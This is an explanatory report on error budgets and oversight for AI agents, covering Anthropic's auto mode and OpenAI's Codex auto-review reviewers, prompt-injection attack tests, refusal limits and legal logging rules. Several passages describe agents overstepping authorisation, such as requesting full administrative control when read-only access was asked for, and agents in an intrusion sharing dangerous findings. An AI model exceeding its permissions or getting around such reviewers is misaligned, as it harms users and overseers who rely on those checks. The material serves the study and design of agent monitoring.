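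Agents that share a model may fail on the same cases, which makes them less reliable as checks on each other. If two agents each make errors in 1% of decisions, both will be wrong in about two of the month's 20,000 decisions if their errors are independent, but in 200 if they always fail together. A checker built on the same model as the agent could therefore miss the agent's errors and wrongly report that the agent is within its error budget.

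Telukunta and colleagues ran into this problem in their own research. They first had one AI model classify incidents twice, with differently worded instructions, and the two results agreed closely. Agreement was lower when they tried a model from another company. Resolving the differences added 13 incidents that the first process had left out, though they later removed one of them. They recommend using different models for the most important checks.

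Interacting agents can also spread a single error. In a hypothetical example from the CASE paper, an agent mistakes a harmless login for a sign of a stolen password and records this in a shared store. Other agents read the entry and lock accounts across the company, while every dashboard shows each agent working normally. A budget for each agent might show no problem, but a shared budget would run down quickly if somebody recognised the lockouts as errors.

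### What AI companies promise

Kurson says in *AI Agents Are Everywhere. Their Operational Reliability Isn't* that no AI laboratory publishes a numerical service level objective for its agents or commits to an error budget. The claim needs some caution because the article is undated and Kurson writes for Nobl9, which sells software for managing such objectives.

The commitments that companies do publish concern availability. In its *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, Google Cloud promises 99.5% monthly uptime for certain models. The figure is the same as the shop's objective, but it applies to downtime, which it limits to about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, so an agent could issue wrong refunds all month without reducing uptime.

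OpenAI's status page similarly reports availability, combined across customers, models and types of error. One entry, *Elevated Errors Rate on ChatGPT Agent* (2025), records service errors in November 2025 that ended about 52 minutes after the company reported identifying the problem. Neither company's page gives a target for the share of agent actions that should be correct. These documents are consistent with Kurson's claim, although laboratories may have unpublished internal targets.

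A laboratory could not easily promise that 99.5% of refunds will be correct, because the right refund depends on each shop's policy and records. The shop has to set that target. But a laboratory could set a target for behaviour that depends less on the customer, such as how often its agents bypass an access control.

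## Automatic approval of actions in coding agents

The refund shop can review its agent's autonomy once a month, but a coding agent may need permission for its next action within seconds. Coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer, where one wrong command can delete work or expose a password. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex used to rely on the user to approve risky actions. Both companies now offer a second AI model that makes these decisions. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. OpenAI released its version, auto-review, in April.

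### How approval became routine

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high rate does not prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, perhaps because they read plans more closely, or only because they have stronger opinions about them.

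Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention is known as approval fatigue. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than working developers, but that was equally true early and late in a session, so it does not explain the decline.

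Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It missed only six that a tester had refused, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they do not show whether the testers or auto mode raised more false alarms.

People also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at OpenAI, where frustrated users gave Codex full access or wrote standing rules that approved whole classes of commands. Users are better protected by looser checks that they leave on than by strict ones that they switch off.

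### How the two reviewers decide

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers reading and searching files, along with any action the user has approved in advance through a narrow rule, and needs no review. The second covers edits to files inside the project, which also skip review because the developer can inspect and reverse them using version control. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewing model. That model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same evidence again, reasoning step by step.

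Codex works in a sandbox, and auto-review examines only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary, such as a blocked network request or an edit outside the permitted folders. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have prompted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three.

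Both reviewers judge whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude Code for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve.

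The companies disagree about what the reviewer should read. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic wanted to stop the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve its actions, and found that including this material made the reviewer worse at judging overeager actions. But without that material, the reviewer sometimes cannot tell where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it wants to cancel. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. In Mohammadi's refund experiment, a fuller record reduced both false alarms and misses. Anthropic's result suggests that extra evidence can worsen the reviewer's judgment when some of it comes from the agent under review, or from web pages and files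 that an attacker could have written.

### Measured error rates

The companies have published these results:

| Reviewer and test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarms |
| Auto mode: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% misses |
| Auto mode: invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% misses |
| Auto mode: dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% misses |
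| Auto-review: real requests that users had approved | Not given | 0.9% refused |
| Auto-review: invented overeager actions | Not given | 9.7% misses |
| Auto-review: invented attacks using planted instructions | Not given | 0.7% misses |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from actions an agent really attempted. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

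OpenAI's 0.9% is a false-alarm rate only if users were right to approve every request, which is doubtful given how people respond to prompts. It also covers only requests to leave the sandbox. The reviewer refused about 0.07% of all Codex's actions. This is lower than Anthropic's 0.4%, but the figures can't be used to rank the reviewers because the two companies' staff do different work and their products send different actions for review.

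The last row covers attacks that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attempts to delete or tamper with data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. They say that most of the additional misses were not serious and researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decision to allow them.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, which produced 253 actions. The miss rate was 81% and the false-alarm rate 19.8%. The account is second-hand, an AI model labelled the actions with some human checking, and the scenarios were much less clear than most daily work. Still, the result is a good reason not to apply the 17% figure to vague instructions.

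Anthropic also paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products. The company attacked each model 720 times with instructions planted in material the agent would read. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with auto-review and 19.03% with full access, so auto-review stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The comparison is weak evidence of which reviewer is better, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models even with permission checks switched off. OpenAI also released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

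Anthropic's evidence from real use is consistent with its tester study but harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

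OpenAI has tested auto-review on some runs from the July 2026 intrusion, in which the agents had worked without it. In preliminary results, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer flagged. Catching most of the dangerous actions might not have been enough. If 700 agents had each attempted one dangerous action and the reviewer had stopped 95% of them, 35 would still have succeeded and could have shared what they found, as agents did in July. But a refusal early in a run might have prevented everything that followed, which a test on stored actions cannot show.

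### Limits on refused actions

When either reviewer refuses an action, it returns a reason and the agent continues working. The agent's instructions are to look for a safer approach and not to pursue the same result by other means. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one extra attempt. By contrast, a false alarm under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe research alerts can pause the work.

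An agent that keeps proposing refused actions eventually reaches a limit:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review, as of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Refusals overall | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| What happens next | The user takes over approvals, or an unattended run ends | Codex stops work on the current request |

Each limit works like a small error budget, except that it counts actions the reviewer blocked rather than failures that took effect. A harmful action that the reviewer misses therefore doesn't count against the budget, while a false alarm counts as much as a real attempt at harm.

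The limit of three matters because a reviewer that usually catches a harmful action may sometimes miss it. If a reviewer had an independent 20% chance of missing each attempt, an agent that kept trying would have a 49% chance of succeeding within three attempts and a 99% chance within 20. Stopping early still helps even though real misses are unlikely to be independent, since a reviewer that catches one attempt will probably catch a similar one.

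Anthropic's and OpenAI's overall limits suit different problems. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 5,000 harmless actions would produce about 20 refusals and have roughly an even chance of reaching Anthropic's limit through false alarms alone. OpenAI counts only recent reviews, so old false alarms do not add up over a long session. However, Anthropic's fixed total will eventually stop an agent that is refused at a low but steady rate, while OpenAI's limit may not.

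Users can overrule some refusals. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of the exact action that auto-review refused, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. Auto mode also has "hard denies", which include sending code or secrets to outsiders. To do this, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This is close to an error budget of zero for the most serious actions.

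### Choosing between a strict and a loose reviewer

Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A company can choose between two reviewers:

| | Strict reviewer | Looser reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% |
| False alarms among 9,980 harmless actions | About 100 | About 10 |
| Harmful actions caught | 16 | 12 |
| Total alerts | About 116 | About 22 |
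| Harmful actions allowed | 4 | 8 |

The strict reviewer prevents four more harmful actions but raises about 94 more alerts. If each alert costs c and each missed action costs H, the strict reviewer is cheaper when

4H > 94c, or H > 23.5c.

The cost of an alert depends on what happens after it:

| What an alert causes | Cost of an alert | The strict reviewer is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
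|---|---|---|
| The agent tries another approach | $0.10 | $2.35 |
| A developer spends five minutes on it | $5 | $117.50 |
| An overnight run stops until morning | $200 | $4,700 |

The cost of a miss depends largely on whether somebody can undo the action. If the agent deletes a file that the developer can restore in a few minutes, the miss might cost $10, and the strict reviewer is worthwhile only if the agent can deal with alerts by itself. Deleting a customer database might cost $2,000 if there is a recent backup and $50,000 if there isn't. With a backup, the looser reviewer is still cheaper for the overnight run. Without one, the strict reviewer is cheaper in all three situations. A leaked password is in between, because the company can replace it but cannot recover anything an outsider has already copied.

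Anthropic faced a similar choice between using only the quick first stage of its reviewer and using both stages. The first stage alone had an 8.5% false-alarm rate and a 6.6% miss rate, compared with 0.4% and 17% for both stages together. In the invented example, adding the second stage would avoid about 810 alerts but let about two more harmful actions through. The first stage alone would therefore be cheaper only if a miss cost at least 390 times as much as an alert. At ten cents per alert, that is $39, and many harmful commands would cost more. But if 8.5% of an agent's harmless actions were refused, it would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 actions, and users would have to go back to approving prompts themselves.

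The calculation also assumes that every alert about a harmful action prevents it. If people handle the alerts, approval fatigue can return. Only 14% of the strict reviewer's alerts are real, compared with 55% of the looser one's. Suppose that developers, tired of false alarms, approve the harmful actions behind half of the strict reviewer's 16 real alerts, but behind only one of the looser reviewer's 12. The strict reviewer would then let through 12 harmful actions and the looser one nine. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) make a similar point about regulators in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*. When AI flags possible violations for people with limited time to review them, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

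Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, but arguably worse for those who examine every action carefully. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

### Checking every action, risky actions or a random sample

A person spending 30 seconds on each of the 10,000 actions would need 83 hours to check them all. An AI reviewer can check them much faster, but it would still raise false alarms about actions that could do almost no harm.

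Both companies therefore check actions according to risk class. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* further divides the actions that reach auto-review. The reviewer can approve low-risk requests automatically, but high-risk ones need sufficient authorisation from the user.

Suppose a company sends only 720 of its agent's 10,000 actions to the strict reviewer, and this group contains 18 of the 20 harmful ones. The reviewer would raise about seven false alarms, compared with 100 if it checked every action. It would miss three or four of the harmful actions in the group, and the other two would never reach it. Between five and six harmful actions would therefore take effect, compared with four if it checked everything. That is a good trade-off for most work. But if the group contained only 12 of the harmful actions, about ten would take effect, more than if the looser reviewer had checked everything.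 The false-alarm rate might also be higher in the risky group, because harmless actions there look more like harmful ones.

The classification therefore needs checking too, which a company could do by later reviewing a random sample of all actions, including those that no reviewer examined. A 2% sample of the 10,000 actions would have only a one-in-three chance of including any of the 20 harmful ones, so the company would need to combine samples from many sessions. Later review cannot undo a leak, but it does not slow the agent down and can reveal harmful actions that the company had misclassified. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and recommends using later audits alongside live monitoring and limits set in advance, since each has its own weaknesses.

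Random checks may also discourage bad behaviour. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, contains the classic economic argument for making checks rare and penalties large. Crime is costly, but so is catching criminals. As Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, Becker looked for the combination of punishment and probability of conviction that would minimise society's total loss. A person who cares only about the expected penalty will obey a rule if

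p × F > G,

where p is the probability of being caught, F the penalty and G the gain from breaking the rule. If the gain is $100 and the authorities catch half of all offenders, the penalty must exceed $200. If they catch only 1%, a penalty above $10,000 has the same effect, and inspection costs far less. In practice, many people could not pay such a fine, and a very large penalty for a small offence seems unjust.

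The argument is harder to apply to a coding agent. A developer can give bad actions a low score during training, and the model may learn to avoid them. But finding a bad action in the transcripts after training does not penalise the model. The penalty would have to fall on people. For example, a team could lose auto mode if it had given its agent too much access.

Gans and Holden (2026) conclude from a theoretical model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that random audits deter misconduct only if evidence of it survives, so even a large penalty may not be enough.

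## Legal record-keeping duties and permitted error rates

Some regulators make record-keeping compulsory because operators have a reason not to keep records they expect to be embarrassing. The EU's AI Act requires logs from certain AI systems but sets no general limit on how often those systems may be wrong. US securities regulators limit the errors in trading records themselves. UK financial regulators require firms to set a limit on disruption to their important services.

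### What the EU AI Act requires systems to log

*Article 12* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider (the company that supplies the system) monitor it after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Article 12 Record-Keeping*.

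Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, marking exams, assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, and some police and border work. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that issues refunds for lamps falls under neither annex. If the same agent also assessed customers' creditworthiness before letting them pay in instalments, that use would be high-risk. Being able to delete a company's database does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk.

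These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

For most systems, Article 12 lets the provider decide which events are relevant. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for credit agents. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each input the system processes, along with identifiers for the data and the training run behind the model. An auditor could then trace a bad decision to the input that triggered it or to the training data.

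*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The record of the desk refund, for example, shows that employee 27 approved it and when, but not whether the employee compared the $234 with the order. The software could record which pages the employee opened and for how long, but that would mean monitoring staff more closely.

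A technical standard could settle some of these questions. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing one on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and national standards bodies had a draft for comment in 2025. If the European Commission formally recognises a European version, providers that follow it can presume they meet the requirements it covers. Without a recognised standard, each provider has to justify its own choice of events to log.

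### How long to keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If a shop's credit agent runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may hold the transcripts and so have to keep them. The duty covers only logs that the AI system generates, so it doesn't require the shop to keep its payment log, though another law, such as tax law, might.

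The six-month minimum for keeping records is longer than the 83 days between OpenAI's access to the Medicare portal and its notice to the agency, but shorter than the period OpenAI was searching in October 2026, which went back to the previous November. A company that deleted its records as soon as they were six months old would have lost them for almost half of that period.

The GDPR, by contrast, allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, and sets no fixed period. The two laws are compatible for the first six months, because the right to erasure does not apply to data that an organisation needs to meet a legal duty. The shop could therefore refuse a customer who asked it to erase a required log after two months. After six months, it would need another justification, such as a legal claim that the customer might still bring.

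A shop that keeps full conversations for 90 days and a coded action record for several years still faces the conflict. If the conversations are part of the logs that Article 12 requires, 90 days is too short. The coded record is still personal data if the shop can match its codes to customers, so several years may be too long. A shop that publishes permanent hashes still needs a deletion date for the records it hashed.

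### Declared accuracy without a fixed limit

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy for its purpose, and the provider must state that level and how it was measured in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum figure, and a single one would hardly suit both an exam marker and a medical device. The provider therefore decides first what level is appropriate, and regulators can then challenge that decision.

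A declared accuracy is weaker than a service level objective. The provider may have measured it on test cases before the sale, and the declaration does not have to include an error budget or a rule for when it runs out. Suppose a provider declares that its credit agent is 99% accurate, and a shop's employees find 12 wrong decisions in a random sample of 400, an error rate of 3%. Chance alone would very rarely produce so many errors if the true rate were 1%. The shop would have good grounds to complain to the provider, but the Act sets no error count at which the shop must switch the agent off.

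Providers and deployers that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Missing logs are probably easier to prove than an inappropriate level of accuracy, because a regulator can ask for a log and see that it does not exist.

### A maximum error rate for trading records

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and quickly recovered. Nearly $1 trillion of market value temporarily disappeared, according to Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then needed months to reconstruct what had happened, largely because it lacked the data. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the National Market System Plan* (2016) describes regulators combining incompatible records from different exchanges, including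 some records that did not identify the customer.

The SEC's remedy was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that tracks each order for shares or options from its origin through any routing, change, cancellation or execution. The SEC adopted the rule requiring it in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, run the database and reported its completion in July 2024. The trail covers orders from people and trading software, and it predates AI agents.

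The 2016 CAT NMS Plan set an initial maximum error rate of 5%. Many brokers had never reported to an audit trail, and the exchanges and FINRA wanted to give them time to learn while still collecting data that regulators could use. They expected to lower the maximum to 1% once a firm had been reporting for a year. But the plan's *Industry Member Transaction Compliance Report Card Glossary*, last updated in May 2024, still lists 5%.

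Brokers report each day's trading by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Corrections are due by 8 a.m. on the third trading day after the trade, and a failed correction does not extend this deadline (CAT NMS Plan, *What is the T+3 error correction timeframe based on*). Regulators receive the corrected and linked data on the fifth trading day. For Monday's trades, reports are due on Tuesday and corrections on Thursday, and regulators receive the final data the following Monday.

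A firm's daily error rate is

(late records + unresolved errors) ÷ records processed.

Unresolved errors include rejected records, events out of sequence, and records that the database cannot link to the rest of the order. A record with several faults counts once. Suppose a broker submits a million records, of which 80,000 contain errors, and corrects 50,000 of those in time. The remaining 30,000 give an error rate of 3%, which is within the limit, although 8% of the original records were wrong.

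### What the error rate misses

The database can check whether a record is complete and fits the other records, but a false price in the right format may pass. The error rate also leaves out orders that a broker never reported and all records in any file that fails its first technical check.

Other firms' reports can reveal some of these omissions. When one broker sends an order to another, both are supposed to report it, and the database tries to match the two records. If the second broker reports nothing, the first broker's record stays unmatched and counts toward the first broker's error rate. The second broker's report card lists it as a "named error", but named errors do not count toward its rate. A broker could therefore have a low error rate partly because it failed to report orders.

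FINRA and the exchanges can discipline firms that break the reporting rules. Each broker receives a monthly report card with its error rate, the rates of similar firms and the number of days its rate exceeded 5%. In *Consolidated Audit Trail*, FINRA advises firms to compare their submissions with their own order records and to review their errors every day, whatever the error rate. Unlike a team at Google with some error budget left, a broker with a 3% error rate must still correct its errors.

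FINRA also used error rates to decide when to retire an older audit trail, OATS. According to SEC (2020), error rates were the main test but not the only one. A-Team Insight reports that FINRA averaged the rates over 180 days across all firms. The thresholds were 5% before correction and 2% afterwards. FINRA retired OATS in September 2021. Measuring both was sensible, because the rate before correction shows how well firms report and the rate afterwards shows how far investigators can rely on the data.

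The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) asks whether the trail should have a specified error rate, and whether the rate should vary with the kind of data. There is a good case for varying it. An investigator can often manage without one of several thousand price quotes, but losing the record of a large sale could ruin the investigation.

### The dispute over cost and personal data

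In 2016, the SEC estimated that running the database would cost about $55.8 million a year. The initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. The plan had anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) gives 154 trillion events for 2024. Cloud computing cost $135 million that year, even though the cost per million events had fallen from $1.25 in 2022 to about 88 cents.

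Regulators have since cut the budget to about $156 million for 2026, still nearly three times the original estimate. Some of the savings came from changes the SEC approved in March 2026, which let the operators delete data older than three years and relax some processing deadlines, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). Anyone investigating an older case will have to rely more on the firms' own records.

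Some trading firms also want to end duplicate reports of orders sent to exchanges. That would save money, but the database needs two reports of the same event to detect that one is missing or different. The SEC has asked whether reports from only one side would be less accurate.

Who should pay is also in dispute. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement, a ruling that Citadel Securities helped to win, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*. The SEC approved a new arrangement in March 2026, with a fee of $0.000001 per share traded, and trading firms have challenged that too. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade association for banks and brokers, blames the overruns on poor governance and calls for the SEC to pay for the database from its own budget.

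The objections to holding personal data have changed the database more than the objections to its cost. The original plan would have stored customers' social security numbers, dates of birth and addresses. The SEC removed these in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Firms no longer have to report individuals' social security numbers, full dates of birth or account numbers |
| February 2025 | Firms no longer have to report names, addresses or years of birth for individuals in the US |
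| January 2026 | The exemptions become permanent and extend to foreign customers and companies, and the operators may delete the details they already hold |

Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, objects to the surveillance itself and defends people's right to trade "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*. Benjamin Schiffrin of Better Markets argues in Bloomberg Law's *SEC Rethinks Market Surveillance Tool Some Investors Want to Axe* that abolishing the audit trail would make the markets more opaque. The current compromise keeps orders without customers' names, so regulators have to request a customer's identity through an older system. This is slower, but a thief who copied the database would learn much less about individual investors.

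Further changes are likely. SEC chairman Atkins has told staff to draft a rule under which firms would report directly to the SEC or a body it appoints, using the existing technology (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026). He expects the transition to last until late 2027.

### UK limits on disruption

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority assume that systems will fail. They require banks, insurers and some other financial firms to identify their important business services, such as making payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. This is the most disruption the firm could accept before the harm became intolerable. The firm chooses the figure, lists the people and systems the service depends on, and must show that it could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible crisis. The transition period ended in 2025, so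 these duties now apply, including to services that use AI.

A bank might set a tolerance of 24 hours for a payments outage because it thinks its customers could manage that long without payments. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that a limit on duration misses the typical failure of an AI system, which keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. In Shelby's example, a lender starts using a credit model on a new group of customers. The model scores every application promptly and the monitoring shows a healthy service, but more and more of its decisions are wrong. The lender never breaches its tolerance because there is no outage.

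Shelby proposes that firms also set tolerances for correctness. They would decide in advance how inaccurate a service could become before they treated it as failed, then monitor its inputs, test it on cases with known answers, and switch to a fallback when accuracy fell too low. The present rules may already allow this, since Shelby says a tolerance can limit the extent of a disruption as well as its duration, but his proposal would make explicit that a wrong answer counts as a disruption.

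Correctness is much harder to measure than an outage. A lender may not learn for months whether a borrower will repay, and it never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is particularly difficult when a firm rents its model from another company, which may change the model without notice. He illustrates his framework with invented cases and does not test whether a correctness tolerance would detect failures sooner.

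### The refund agent under each approach

None of these rules covers the refund shop's agent, but the shop could copy each approach. Suppose it keeps logs as the AI Act requires, limits errors in its records as the trading rules do, and sets an impact tolerance of 24 hours without refunds. Four incidents would have different consequences:

| Incident | AI Act logging | Limit on record errors | 24-hour tolerance |
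|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $260 instead of $234 and logs the payment accurately | The evidence is in the log, but no numerical limit applies | No error | No breach |
| The agent pays the right amount, but the log omits the approval | Possibly an inadequate log | One error | No breach |
| The agent promises a refund but never requests it | The promise is in the log if the provider chose to record replies | One error, if every promise must match a payment | No breach |
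| Refunds stop for 30 hours | The log may show failed requests | No error if the reports are complete and on time | Breach |

The third row shows the most useful idea in the trading rules, which is to match records against each other. If the shop required each promise to match a payment, and each payment to match an eligibility check, it would find many of the false claims and skipped steps that a simple payment log misses. These checks could run automatically, without an employee deciding whether the refund was right. The $260 payment would still pass unless the software also compared the amounts.

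A limit of 5% would be far too loose, though. With 20,000 refunds a month and six tool calls each, the shop would produce about 4,000 records a day and could have errors in 200 of them. A missing lookup record would count the same as a missing payment record, so all 200 errors could be missing payment records, affecting almost a third of the day's 667 refunds. A separate limit close to zero for payments and approvals would suit the shop better.

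The shop might extend its impact tolerance to wrong refunds by deciding that the service has failed if more than 2% of decisions are wrong. It could test the agent every day on 200 past cases with known answers and switch it off after six or more mistakes. If the agent's true error rate were 0.5%, the test would cause a false alarm about once in five years. If a faulty update raised the rate to 10%, the test would almost certainly detect it on the first day. But at an error rate of exactly 2%, the test would reach six mistakes on only about one day in five. The past cases may also not reflect whatever is causing new mistakes, such as a refund policy that the shop changed last week.

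Switching the agent off helps only if somebody else can issue the refunds. Shelby argues that a human fallback counts only if the firm keeps enough staff and they practise the work. Just approving every refund would keep about four full-time employees busy, and deciding each one from scratch would take longer. If the shop had dismissed the employees who used to do this work, switching the agent off would stop all refunds, and after 24 hours the shop would also breach its tolerance for outages.
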